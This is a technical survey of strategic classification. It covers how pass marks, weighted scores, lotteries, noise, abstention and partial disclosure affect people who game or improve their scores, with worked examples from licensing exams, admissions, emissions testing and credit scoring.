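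The examples still show that a search limited to single thresholds can miss the best rule. They also show again that accuracy is an incomplete measure of a rule's quality. In the second example, the narrow band is the more accurate rule, but only about 35 of the 611 certificates it grants per 10,000 applicants go to trained workers.

### Two marks instead of one

With a single score, the designer can make memorising less worthwhile only by moving the cutoff or using an odd rule. A second measurement gives the designer more options. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, consider a student who divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. The teacher sees only the resulting marks and announces how they combine into a grade.

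In their example, students receive one mark for a test and one for homework. An hour of study adds 2 points to both marks. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test mark, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 to the homework mark. If the grade depended on only one mark, students would gain more by cheating than by studying.

But a student who wants to replace an hour of study must raise both marks by 2 points. That takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, so studying is quicker. If marks rise in proportion to effort and the test has weight *w* in the grade, an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade, an hour of cheating adds 3*w* and an hour of copying adds 3 × (1 − *w*). Studying therefore raises the grade most when *w* is between one third and two thirds.

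If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, a student could use them to earn the marks from an hour of study in 48 minutes. No weights, and no other monotone rule (one under which a higher mark never hurts), could then make a student study. The student could always switch to cheating and copying, get the same marks, and use the time saved to raise them further.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a teacher can induce a combination of activities if and only if no other combination produces marks at least as high with less effort. If any monotone rule can induce a combination, so can a weighted sum of the marks. Whether a combination can be induced depends on which activities it includes, not on how much of each the teacher wants, how much time students have or how quickly returns diminish, though the right weights depend on all three.

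The proof uses duality, a standard result about linear optimisation. The first problem is to find the least time needed to match the marks from an hour of study. Its dual is to choose weights for the marks that make the weighted total from an hour of study as large as possible, while no activity earns more than 1 an hour. The two problems have the same optimal value. So if matching an hour of study takes at least an hour, there are weights under which study earns 1 an hour and no activity earns more, and these are the weights in the rule.

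The teacher may accept many combinations of effort and want to induce the best one. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that finding it is computationally easy if the teacher would accept only a few activities, or if one rule can induce all the acceptable activities together. In general the problem is NP-hard, even for well-behaved objectives.

The restriction to monotone rules excludes negative thresholds and two-cut rules. Two further assumptions are that marks involve no luck and that students always want a higher grade. But a candidate for a licence has no reason to do more work than it takes to pass. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies this pass/fail case, in which people invest enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability and may not fully understand the rule.

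*Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* exactly solves a pass/fail problem with two features, one that people can raise only by improving and one that they can raise only by gaming. The designer maximizes true positives minus false positives. If the rule that best describes who deserves to pass already encourages improvement, it is optimal. Otherwise, the algorithm compares the best linear rule that encourages improvement with the best one that encourages gaming. To find the best rule that encourages improvement, it only needs to consider rules that weight the two features in proportion to the costs of raising them, so that gaming raises the score no more per unit of cost than improving does.

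### Where to put a pass mark to raise skill

A designer may care more about how much people improve than about sorting them correctly. *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2020) studies this objective. In its model, a person's quality is a weighted sum of many features, only some of which the designer can see. Changing features costs *c* per unit of distance, and the designer wants the highest average quality after people respond, regardless of who passes.

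If the reward rises steadily with the score, the designer should weight each visible feature in proportion to its importance for quality. Choosing these weights requires no information about the population.

A pass mark is harder to design because it motivates only people who are just below it. People who already pass have no reason to move, and neither do those for whom passing would take more effort than it is worth. The total improvement is the number of people close enough to respond, multiplied by how far they move on average and by how much each unit of movement adds to quality.

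Haghtalab and colleagues give an example in which weighting the visible features by their effect on quality works badly. Quality depends equally on three features, and the designer can see the second and third. Everybody starts at 0 on the second feature, and values on the third are spread evenly from −10 to 10. People will move at most 1 unit to pass. A rule that gives the visible features equal weight gets only about 7% of people to move, and average quality rises by at most 0.03. A rule that ignores the third feature and requires 1 unit of the second gets everybody to move, and average quality rises by 0.58.

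Finding the best pass mark in general involves finding where people bunch together, which is hard when there are many features. The algorithm that Haghtalab and colleagues propose assumes that a tool is available to find these dense regions and that measurements contain some random noise. It guarantees about a quarter of the best possible improvement. That is a weak guarantee for a licensing body with one test, which could try every pass mark, but it also covers problems with many features, where trying every rule is impossible.

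### Telling improvement from gaming

All these methods assume that the designer knows which activities make people better. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) argue in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that this is causal knowledge, and that nobody can design for improvement without it.

Miller and colleagues give the example of a company that hires software engineers partly on their contributions to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, or good engineers may be more likely to contribute. The company's past data could look the same in both cases. If it rewards contributions, engineers improve in the first case but only add to their record in the second. They therefore define the improvement a rule causes as the average change in what people deserve once they have responded to it. If there is no increase, they say the rule encourages gaming.

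A good rule can use features that do not cause the desired quality. An exam mark, for example, is an effect of skill, and writing a higher mark on someone's paper would not make them a better nurse. But a rule based on marks can still make people train if training is an easy enough way to raise the mark. Miller and colleagues construct a case where people find it easier to change the cause and its effect together than to change the effect alone. So the designer needs to know how hard different changes are for people, as well as which features are causes.

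Their main theorem shows that a designer who can always find a rule that causes improvement, when one exists, must know enough to work out which way influence runs between linked features. Suppose an analyst has a method that always finds such a rule, and knows which features are directly linked but not the direction of influence. The analyst applies the method once to each linked pair, treating the second feature as the quality to improve and supposing that people can change only the first. If the method finds a rule, the first feature influences the second; otherwise, the second influences the first.

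The theorem assumes that changing a cause can always raise the average of its effect, which is true in many standard models. Miller and colleagues prove a similar result for cost functions that assign a positive cost to improving and zero cost to getting worse, the kind Milli and colleagues used to measure the social burden. Experiments can often reveal the direction of an influence when past data cannot, so Miller and colleagues do not claim that the causal problem is impossible to solve.

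*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) objects that it is sometimes meaningless to call a visible feature causal or non-causal, because people often change it through a hidden action that may or may not improve them. The licensing exam fits this description, since both training and memorising raise the mark. The designer still faces a causal problem, but now has to find out what people did to get their marks.

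Imitation may be hard to detect from the marks alone. In the training example with a cut of −0.26, 87.0% of applicants pass if nobody can memorise past papers. If memorising is possible on the terms described above, 86.2% pass, but the share who have trained falls from 91.1% to 72.5%. To notice this fall, a licensing body would need evidence from outside the exam, for example from observing a random sample of new certificate holders at work.

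## Limited places, lotteries and deliberately blurred rules

So far, the licensing body has been free to certify as many workers as it liked. When places are limited, as at a college with 200 places, a single cutoff on the score is sometimes no longer the best rule. A sharp cutoff also has a weakness where people can game their scores, because it gives everyone just below it a strong reason to raise their scores. Some designers do better with a lottery, or by deliberately using the score less than they could.

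### When places are limited

Penn and Patty allow for a quota by requiring that the share of people who get the reward is at most *q*. This share is

base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR.

In the training example, 87.0% of applicants pass at the cut of −0.26, so a body with certificates for only half its applicants could not use that cut. To get as much training as possible within that limit, it would raise its cut from 0.5 to 0.97, where half the applicants pass and 96% train. If it cared only about accuracy, it could keep the negative rule, because fewer than 6% of applicants pass under it.

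Both bodies still use a threshold, and Penn and Patty conclude that every designer should, whatever the quota. They prove this with the method of bins described earlier, except that *X* and *Y*, the weights on a bin's trained and untrained workers, now include a penalty λ for each place the designer fills.

The proof, in the version dated 15 December 2025, leaves out the case where *X* and *Y* are both zero. This does no harm without a quota, but it can with one. For a designer who maximises accuracy, *X* and *Y* are both zero when λ, the multiplier on the quota, is 2π − 1 and the incentive term ξ is −2π(1 − π), where π is the base rate. λ can take that value when more than half of people comply and the quota binds.

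The following counterexample is not in the paper. The test is the one in the training example, the certificate is worth 1, and the body may certify at most half of all applicants. Under any rule, 45% of workers train. The other 55% have training costs spread evenly between 0 and 0.3, so each increase of 0.01 in the incentive gap leads another 1.83% of all workers to train, until everybody does.

| Rule | Share who train | Share certified | Accuracy |
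|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everybody | 45% | 0% | 55% |
| Certify scores of 1.5 or more | 89% | 28% | 37.5% |
| Certify scores of 1 or more | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Mix a cut with a lottery | 77% | 50% | 56.2% |

No threshold that stays within the quota does better than refusing everybody. Under the mixed rule, the body applies a threshold of 0.5 to a randomly chosen 46% of applicants and gives each of the others a 41% chance of a certificate, whatever their score. Overall, a trained worker has a 54.0% chance of a certificate and an untrained worker has a 36.4% chance.

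Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate in a square explains the result. Along any line where the gap between the two rates is constant, accuracy is highest at one end. If more than half of people comply, that is the generous end, which uses the most places. The quota rules out that end, so the best remaining rule on the line may lie between the two ends. If fewer than half comply, the strict end is better, and the quota does not rule it out.

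The body does not strictly need a lottery, because certifying scores from 0.23 to 1.71 produces the same two rates. A band can in fact match any rule in the middle of the square. Fix the false positive rate, and slide a band with that rate from the lowest scores up to the highest. Its true positive rate rises continuously from the lowest possible value to the highest, so at some point it equals that of the rule in question. Penn and Patty's result therefore survives a quota if the designer searches bands as well as thresholds. (They assume that costs vary smoothly over the whole number line, which these do not, but a smooth distribution close enough to this one would leave the mixed rule ahead.)

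Few bodies would want the mixed rule, though. Under the accuracy measure, every trained worker refused for lack of a place counts as a mistake, so the body gains by having some untrained workers to refuse. With the cut at 1, the body awards just as many certificates, all to trained workers, and everybody trains. A body with a minimum-precision objective would prefer that cut. The mixed rule also relies on commitment. Once the body had the scores, it could reach 63% accuracy by giving its places to the top half of applicants, but if workers expected that, they would all train and accuracy would be 50%.

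### Lotteries that keep people where they are

When people can change only their scores, a designer can usually undo the gaming by raising the cutoff. This fails when the cutoff would have to exceed the maximum score. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg) gives an example. Half the applicants score 1 and half score 2, the maximum, and only those who start with a 2 deserve to pass. Moving from 1 to 2 uses up half the value of acceptance. If the designer accepts only a score of 2, everyone with a 1 moves up. Every fixed rule here treats all applicants alike, so none is more than 50% accurate.

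If the designer instead accepts everyone with a 2 and tosses a coin for everyone with a 1, moving up would improve a person's chance by one half. That is not enough to make the move worthwhile, so nobody moves. All the deserving applicants get in along with half of the others, and accuracy is 75%. The lottery helps because it reduces the reward for gaming.

Braverman and Garg also study efficiency, which they define as accuracy minus the average effort that deserving people put into getting accepted. Unlike the social burden that Milli and colleagues use, efficiency counts only effort that people actually make. Braverman and Garg prove that at least one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to move, provided that moving to a less qualified position takes no effort and a detour never takes less effort than the direct route.

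The proof converts any rule into one of this kind. For each starting point, work out the best net payoff a person there could get under the old rule, which is the chance of acceptance at the best destination minus the cost of reaching it. The new rule gives people that number as their chance of acceptance if they stay put. Three things follow:

- Nobody gains by moving, because the new chances never differ between two points by more than it costs to go from one to the other.
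- Undeserving people get in no more often than before, because a payoff after costs cannot exceed the chance of acceptance it came from.
- Deserving people may get in less often, but they lose no more in chances than they save in effort.

Efficiency therefore cannot fall, provided effort counts at least as much as accuracy. Braverman and Garg note that the theorem fails when effort counts for less.

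The theorem implies that the harder it is for people to change their scores, the faster the chance of acceptance can rise with the score without tempting anyone to change theirs. A designer who can write a separate rule for each group therefore achieves at least as much efficiency in a group that finds this harder as in one that finds it easier. Milli and colleagues found that the group that finds it harder carries the heavier burden, but they studied a single rule for everyone.

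### Why the lottery tends to collapse

In the example with two marks, nobody games the test, so the designer knows exactly who deserves to pass. The designer could then drop the coin flip and accept only the people with a 2, which would be 100% accurate. But if applicants expect this, everyone with the lower mark moves up to a 2, and accuracy falls to 50%.

Braverman and Garg prove that, under their assumptions, whenever a randomised rule is more accurate than every fixed rule, the designer can do better still by abandoning it once people have responded. If the designer could not gain by abandoning the rule, then at any score where acceptance was random, the people presenting that score would have to be half deserving and half not. Otherwise, accepting or refusing them all would be more accurate. But then refusing them all would be just as accurate as choosing at random, so a fixed rule would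 do as well as the randomised rule.

When there are many other colleges, a single college has an even weaker reason to follow through on an announced lottery, because its lottery barely changes what applicants do. The law may also require an institution to treat identical applicants the same way. Braverman and Garg suggest making the information noisier instead, for example by restricting what the institution may see.

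In the two-mark example, suppose the designer sees a report of each person's mark that is wrong one time in four, and accepts everyone whose report is a 2. A person with a 1 gets in a quarter of the time by staying put and three quarters of the time by moving up. The difference is again one half, so nobody moves, and accuracy is 75%. This time the designer has no reason to change the rule, since a person with a reported 2 is 75% likely to deserve acceptance. The noise therefore deters people from moving, as the coin did, without the designer having to commit to the rule in advance. Braverman and Garg also give cases in which the right amount of noise makes a single rule equally accurate for two groups with different costs and more accurate overall.

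### Choosing between two rules at random

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, study a designer who announces a set of classifiers and the probability of using each, then draws one at random for each person. The best such mixture is at least as accurate as the best single classifier, because the designer can always put all the probability on one.

Suppose a licensing body sets a written and a practical exam, and trained workers pass both. A certificate is worth 1, and an untrained worker can bluff through either exam at a cost of 0.6, or through both at a cost of 1.2. If the body announces that it will mark only the written exam, untrained workers bluff through it, because the certificate is worth more than 0.6. If it instead tosses a coin after the exams to decide which one to mark, untrained workers don't bluff, because bluffing through one exam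 costs 0.6 for a half chance worth only 0.5, and bluffing through both costs more than the certificate is worth.

Geary and Gouk call this effect deterrence, and they identify two others. In dilution, gaming either classifier is worthwhile but gaming both is not, so people game one and are accepted half the time instead of always. In settling, a person who already satisfies one of the two classifiers accepts a half chance because improving on it is not worth the effort. All three effects also affect deserving people, who sometimes need to change their features to be accepted. The mixture is better than its parts on average only if the people it discourages are mostly undeserving, which is more likely when both classifiers are accurate but open to different kinds of gaming.

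Geary and Gouk tested the idea on data about house prices, consumer credit and card fraud, using pairs of decision trees, which classify by a sequence of yes-or-no splits. At the level of gaming difficulty that favoured it most, the mixture was more accurate than the best single tree by 15 percentage points on house prices, 8 on consumer credit and 13 on card fraud. They weighted the two classes equally, so guessing would score 50%. When gaming was very hard or almost effortless, the mixture and the single tree did equally well, and on the credit data the mixture was slightly worse at one intermediate level of difficulty. Using more than two trees added little. The datasets were real, but Geary and Gouk simulated the gaming with a formula.

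These figures compare the mixture with one tree at a time. A fixed rule that required the approval of both trees would also force people to game both, just as the licensing body in the example could mark both exams and get the same result without a coin. It is not known how much of the mixture's gain such a rule would achieve. Randomising has a clearer advantage where checking everything costs too much, as in tax audits. It also still works when people share information, whereas hiding a fixed rule does not, as the next section explains. People must still trust the draw, and Geary and Gouk suggest audited or publicly verifiable randomness.

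### Declining to decide

Some designers can also put off a decision, for example by sending a doubtful case to a human examiner. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) adds this option to a classifier whose cutoff stays fixed. The designer announces in advance which scores it will leave undecided. Its loss is *c* for each undecided case and 1 for each wrong decision. The option can never leave the designer worse off, because the designer may choose not to use it.

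In their main example, scores spread evenly from −2 to 2, and people with a positive score deserve acceptance. People will raise their score by up to *K* to be accepted. With a cutoff of 0 and no abstention, everyone between −*K* and 0 climbs to 0 and is wrongly accepted, so the average loss is *K*/4. If *K* is below 2 and *c* is below one half, the best policy of the kind they consider leaves all scores between −*K* and *K* undecided. A person then needs a score of *K* to be accepted, which is within reach of every deserving person but no one else. The only loss comes from the undeserving people between −*K* and 0, who remain undecided, so the average loss falls to *cK*/4. If *K* is 1 and *c* is 0.2, the loss falls from 25% to 5%.

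The benefit comes from the upper edge of the undecided zone, which works like a higher pass mark. Alkarmi and colleagues require the zone to extend equally far on both sides of the cutoff. If the designer abstained only between 0 and *K* and refused everyone below 0, no one would end up undecided and the loss would be zero. Raising the cutoff to *K* would achieve the same. In this example, abstention makes up for a cutoff that the designer cannot move. It would have more value of its own where scores are noisy.

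Abstention can also lead to more gaming. If *K* is 3.5, even requiring the highest score, 2, does not keep out every undeserving person. Fewer undeserving people game the test than without abstention (37.5% of the population instead of 50%), but each has to reach a score of 2 instead of 0. The distance undeserving people move, averaged over the whole population, rises from 0.5 to about 1.03.

### Giving gameable data less weight

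The rules so far give a yes or a no. Many designers instead choose a point on a scale, such as a search ranking, an interest rate or the size of a scholarship. They can reduce the incentive to game the rule by making the result depend less on the data, and Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much less.

Each person in their model has a true quality, which the designer wants to match, and a gaming ability, which may reflect skill, money or a lack of scruples. The designer announces a weight *b* and sets

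result = *b* × score + a constant.

People respond in proportion to the weight, so that

score = quality + *b* × gaming ability.

A student's test mark, for example, reflects both what she knows and how much coaching she could get, and coaching affects the mark more when more depends on it. If everyone had the same gaming ability, the designer could subtract the same amount from every score and lose nothing. The problem is that gaming ability differs, and the designer cannot tell those differences apart from differences in quality.

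Suppose that quality and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. With the best constant, the result misses a person's quality by (1 − *b*) times how far that quality is from average, less *b*² times how far the gaming ability is from average. The average squared error is therefore

(1 − *b*)² + *b*⁴.

| Weight on the score | How the designer arrives at it | Average squared error |
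|---|---|---|
| 0 | ignores the score | 1.00 |
| 1 | fits the rule to data from before anyone gamed | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | refits until the rule stops changing | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | commits, allowing for the response | 0.29 |

A designer who ignores gaming does as badly as one who discards the data. The weight of 0.68 is the no-commitment equilibrium because, when people respond to it, a regression of quality on score gives 0.68 again. The best weight is lower, for the same reason that the licensing body gains by moving away from its equilibrium cut. Here, a lower weight reduces gaming, which makes the scores more informative.

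The designer is again tempted to abandon the committed weight once people have responded to it. When that weight is 0.59, a regression on their scores gives 0.74, and switching to 0.74 would cut the error from 0.29 to 0.26.

Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is below every positive equilibrium weight, however quality and gaming ability are related. They conclude that designers with several kinds of data should reduce the weight most on whatever people can change most easily. A credit score, for instance, should give more weight to the length of a borrower's history and less to how much of the credit limit is in use, if the history is harder to manipulate.

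A single college cannot easily follow this advice, because it would lose good students to its competitors if it gave test marks less weight than is best once students have taken the test. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect a competitive market to end up at the equilibrium weight, and they see a case for government intervention.

Their result reverses if the designer cares enough about measuring gaming ability. A student who is good at preparing for exams may do well at university, and a higher weight reveals more about that ability. In the example above, the designer should set the weight above its equilibrium value once gaming ability makes up more than 38% of what the designer wants to measure. The result may also reverse if the designer values the effort people make. Frankel and Kartik consider only rules in which the outcome changes linearly with the score, so their theorem doesn't cover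 a pass mark.

### Tests that people can falsify

Lotteries reappear when the decision is pass or fail. The leading example in *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) is the emissions test, which some carmakers have passed by installing software that cuts pollution only during the test. Each car has a true state *s*, which is its distance inside (positive) or outside (negative) the legal limit. The maker can secretly present the car as having another state, at a cost that rises with the distance between the two states. The regulator wants to approve exactly the cars with a state of 0 or more.

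The best test sets an operating standard above the legal one and approves any car that appears to meet it with chance *p*, the highest chance any car gets. Any other car's chance is *p* minus the cost of faking its way up to the operating standard, or zero if that is negative, so its maker gains nothing by faking.

This is the same schedule that Braverman and Garg use, but here some makers cheat. Makers of cars between the legal standard and the operating standard do equally well by faking or being honest, and the regulator wants them to fake, because their cars are legal and deserve the higher chance. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and prove that the best test must produce it. Without it, the regulator would have to give all legal cars the top chance directly, and makers of cars just outside the limit could get the same chance by faking very little. The two theories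 differ because Braverman and Garg count the burden on deserving people, while the regulator here cares only whether the right cars pass.

Their numerical example has states spread evenly from −3 to 2. Approval is worth 1 to the maker, and faking a distance *d* reduces its payoff by γ × *d*/(1 + *d*), where a higher γ makes cheating harder. The last two columns, calculated from these assumptions, show the regulator's payoff as a share of what it would get if nobody could cheat.

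| γ | Operating standard | Chance for legal cars | Chance for a car just outside the limit | Payoff from the best test | Payoff from the best plain pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | 13% | 98% | 56% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 13% | 77% | 0% |

When cheating is hard, the regulator only needs to raise the pass mark, as in the simplest cases of strategic classification. When γ is 1.3, the scale is too short to raise it far enough. A plain pass mark at 2 would let in every car with a state above −1.33. The best test instead gives illegal cars a small chance of approval if their makers stay honest, and so turns nearly all of them away. When γ is 1, faking any distance costs less than certain approval is worth, so the regulator learns nothing from a plain pass mark. The best test then has to refuse even legal cars 20% of the time, to keep the makers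 of the dirtiest cars from cheating.

Perez-Richet and Skreta also show how a regulator can avoid having to commit to a decision rule. The test in their model reports only "approve" or "reject", and the decision-maker sees nothing else. The average approved car is good enough to approve and the average rejected car is not, so the decision-maker is willing to follow the report. They prove that the regulator would gain nothing by also committing to a decision rule. The regulator needs to commit only to the test, which is easier to check than a promise to ignore evidence.

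Perez-Richet and Skreta's analysis differs from Frankel and Kartik's in why information is lost. Everybody in the emissions example has the same known costs of cheating, which a designer with a continuous scale could allow for. Information is lost because the decision is all or nothing, so cars of many different qualities present the same result. If the regulator could observe how much faking occurred, it could treat results as less convincing the more faking lay behind them. They find that when faking costs nothing, a test can be useful only if the regulator does this.

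*Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies an employer who tests a new worker during probation and at each moment can hire him, fire him or go on testing. An unsuitable worker can pay to imitate a suitable one, and the need to deter this limits how intensively the employer can test. An employer who cannot commit to future tests almost always uses either a test that can produce only a pass, which leads to hiring, or one that can produce only a failure, which leads to firing. An employer who can commit keeps the same test throughout probation, even when she is nearly certain whether the worker is suitable.

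## When the designer does not know how people respond

The calculations so far assume that the designer knows how people will respond. A real licensing body would have to estimate what the certificate is worth to workers and what training costs them. It would also have to guess whether workers understand the rule, judge their chances correctly and decide independently of one another.

### What a wrong estimate costs

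Suppose the body is wrong only about the value of the certificate. The body announces a rule designed for a value of 4, but workers respond to the true value. Each cell of the table gives the rule's accuracy, then the share of workers who train.

| Rule: certify... | True value 2 | True value 4 | True value 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| scores of −0.26 or more | 68.1%, 56.9% train | 85.2%, 91.1% train | 89.6%, over 99.9% train |
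| scores of −1.55 or less | 83.6%, 11.1% train | 87.0%, 7.5% train | 91.2%, 3.0% train |
| scores of 0.5 or more | 69.1%, 70.3% train | 69.1%, 98.0% train | 69.1%, over 99.9% train |
| nobody | 84.1%, 15.9% train | 84.1%, 15.9% train | 84.1%, 15.9% train |

If the certificate is worth only 2, both of the rules chosen for accuracy do worse than refusing everybody. If it is worth 8, both do better than the body planned, though a positive cut of about −0.69 would do better still, with 94.4% accuracy. Underestimating the certificate's value therefore only means missing a better rule, while overestimating it can leave the body worse off than if it had issued no certificates.

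The factor TPR + FPR − 1 in the incentive term is the change in accuracy for each point of difference between the base rate and its forecast. For the cut at −0.26 that is half a point, so a base rate 34 points below forecast lowers accuracy by 17 points. For the negative rule it is more than nine tenths of a point, but the base rate is less than 4 points from its forecast. At a cut of 0.5 the factor is zero, so the accuracy in that row never changes.

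The margin for error is small. The positive rule does worse than refusing everybody once the certificate is worth less than about 3.8, and the negative rule does worse below about 2.3. Inattention has the same effect. If about 3 workers in 100 never hear of the certificate, the positive rule no longer does better than refusing everybody.

A wrong estimate does not cause this harm to a body that wants as many trained workers as possible, because its best cut is 0.5 in every case.

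### People who aim at the wrong cut

The standard response model is even more fragile when people can change only their scores. In the earlier example, the true standard is 50 and people will climb at most 2 points, so the designer can publish a cut of 52 without making mistakes. But if everyone misjudges the cut by a tenth of a point and believes it is 51.9, they climb no further than that, and the designer refuses every deserving person who started below 52.

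A more realistic assumption is that people make different errors. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) traces this kind of model to a 2021 paper by Jagadeesan and colleagues, in which people respond to a randomly shifted copy of the rule. Suppose each person misreads the cut by up to one point in either direction, with all errors equally likely, and 1% of candidates start at each point on the scale. A cut of 52 then misjudges 1.25% of candidates, because half of those who need to climb aim too low. Any cut from 50 to 51 misjudges 0.75%, the lowest possible rate. The best cut has moved back towards the one the designer would use if nobody gamed the score.

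Cutoffs from 50 to 51 are all equally accurate, but a cutoff of 51 is harsher on deserving people than a cutoff of 50. At 50, the designer's only mistakes are accepting undeserving people, while at 51, two thirds of the mistakes are rejecting deserving people.

The training example is less sensitive to this sort of error, because the score is noisy and no worker can stop exactly at the cut. The cut is −0.26, and if every worker believes it is 0.1 lower, the share who train falls from 91.1% to 88.1% and accuracy falls from 85.2% to 83.7%. If they believe it is 0.1 higher, more of them train and accuracy rises to 86.3%.

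### Telling people part of the rule

Cohen and colleagues study people who begin with shared beliefs about which rule the designer may be using. The designer can narrow those beliefs by announcing a set of possible rules, as when a company tells candidates which topics an interview will cover. The announcement must be truthful, so the set has to include the actual rule.

When the rule is a cut on a single score, set at or above the true standard, anyone who gets in when people only partly know the rule would also get in if they knew it fully. This is because a person willing to raise their score to the cut without being sure it will work would also do so if sure. Full disclosure therefore lets in at least as many people as any vaguer policy. A designer who cares only about not refusing deserving people should disclose everything. One who cares only about keeping undeserving people out never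 does worse by disclosing nothing than by disclosing everything, though Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which disclosing part of the rule does better than either.

A designer who cares about both kinds of mistake gains from vagueness if it discourages mainly the undeserving. In one example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, people deserve to pass if they score 1.9 or more, acceptance is worth 1, and climbing costs as much as the distance climbed. If the designer discloses the cut, accuracy is at most 55%, because even a cut at 2 lets in everyone who starts above 1. Suppose instead that people think there is a 90% chance that the cut is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2. Those who start between 0.9 and 1.8 climb to 1.8 and stop, because climbing the remaining 0.2 would raise their chance of acceptance by only 10 percentage points. Only people who start above 1.9 go on to 2, so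 if the cut is actually 2, the designer makes no mistakes.

In this example, people's beliefs are badly wrong. Nearly half the population moves up to 1.8 every time, and the designer rejects all of them. Later candidates would soon hear about this, so the arrangement, like a hidden cutoff, lasts only until people learn from the results.

Vagueness about a range works in a similar way. Suppose the designer with a true standard of 50 now applies a cut of exactly 50, but people think every cut from 48.5 to 51.5 is equally likely. Climbing one point takes effort worth half the value of acceptance, and people think it adds only a third to their chance of acceptance, so nobody climbs. The designer makes no mistakes and no deserving person wastes effort. If people narrow the range to between 49.5 and 50.5, each point is worth the effort. Everyone within 2 points of the top of the range then climbs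 there, and undeserving people who started above 48.5 get in. Cohen and colleagues give an exact solution for evenly spread beliefs and prove that choosing the best announcement is NP-hard for arbitrary beliefs.

They also show that the people facing the rule may be unable to work out their own best response. The number of steps needed can grow exponentially with the number of possible rules, even if the cost of changing features is ordinary distance. In such cases, a model that assumes exact best responses describes people poorly.

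### Misjudged chances

Psychologists have found that people regularly depart from the standard model. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) builds three of these departures into strategic classification, drawing on prospect theory, an account of how people make risky choices. People feel losses more strongly than gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point, and treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller.

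A designer who ignores such habits can err in two directions, which Lv and colleagues call over-defence and under-defence. Over-defence means raising the cut to stop gaming that does not happen. For example, Lv and colleagues count the effort of changing one's features as a loss and by default weight losses 2.25 times as heavily as usual. In the example with the standard of 50, that alone would reduce the distance people are willing to climb from 2 points to about 0.9, so a cut of 52 would refuse deserving people who start between 50 and 51.1. Under-defence means setting the cut too low because the designer underestimates how far people will go, which lets undeserving people through.

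Misjudged chances also affect whether people train. In the training example with a cut of −0.26, the true chances of a certificate are 89.6% with training and 60.3% without. If workers distort these probabilities according to the formula Lv and colleagues use, at its default setting, they act as if the chances were 77.7% and 52.5%. Training then seems to raise their chances by 25.2 percentage points instead of 29.4, so fewer of them train, and accuracy falls from 85.2% to 81.9%.

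The same distortion makes the negative rule more accurate. The rule gives untrained workers a 6.1% chance of a certificate and trained workers a 0.5% chance, but workers treat these as 12.3% and 2.5%. This makes staying untrained more attractive, so training falls to 3.7% and accuracy rises from 87.0% to 90.5%. The negative rule's lead over the positive one grows from 1.8 points to 8.5. So if people overrate small chances, a designer who maximises accuracy has a stronger reason to reward the lowest scores.

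Lv and colleagues tested their method on five real datasets and one synthetic one. A classifier trained for perfectly rational people lost 5 to 8 points of accuracy when the simulated people had biases. A second classifier, trained with the biases in mind, was 9 to 13 points more accurate than the first on those people. When people were rational, its accuracy ranged from 3 points below the first classifier's to 1 point above. But a program generated all the responses, using the same kinds of bias that the second classifier was trained for. The comparison therefore measures how much accuracy is lost when the model doesn't match behaviour, and a designer cannot use it to learn which model is right.

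### Misjudged weights

A small experiment suggests that people respond imperfectly even to a rule they can see. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, recruited 100 participants online and asked them to advise a family member who was applying to college. Each participant saw a bar chart of the true weights an AI system would use to score the application. They had 10 hours to divide between two or four parts of the application, such as the résumé and the cover letter. The first four hours spent on any part added 5 points each to that part's score, the next four added 2.5 each, and any further hour added 1.

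| Version | Participants | Found a best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts, similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four parts, similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two parts, unequal weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four parts, unequal weights | 24 | 1 |

Most participants divided their time well when the weights were similar and badly when they differed. With two unequal parts, the best plan gave 8 hours to the more important one, and participants gave it about 6 on average. With four unequal parts, the best plan again gave the most important one 8 hours, but participants gave it less than 4, and 18 of the 24 spent time on a LinkedIn profile that should have received none. Some made the opposite mistake and put all their time into the most important part.

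Participants earned a flat hourly rate, did none of the work they were allocating and had no pass mark to reach, so the figures are weak evidence of how hard people would try with a college place at stake. They are more relevant to rules that use weights to steer effort, like the teacher's mix of test and homework marks described earlier. If people spread their effort more evenly than the weights imply, a designer has a reason to use few weights and keep them close together.

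Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that such confusion can help or hurt a designer who wants to prevent gaming. People who misread the weights may aim at the wrong combination of features and fall short of the cut. The designer benefits if most of those who fall short are undeserving, but would do better with people who respond rationally if most are deserving. In the October 2024 version, the two conditions are swapped in the proposition but correct in the explanation beside it. In one of their numerical examples, even a designer who allowed for the bias perfectly did worse than with rational people.

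### People who respond to one another

In the standard model, what a person does depends only on that person's circumstances and the rule. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Beyond Independent Manipulation* and let people copy others whom the classifier accepted. An applicant looks for a similar person who was accepted and changes their own features until the two are within a set distance. The paper proves that no response function based only on the applicant's own features and the rule can describe this behavior, because it also depends on the accepted people's features.

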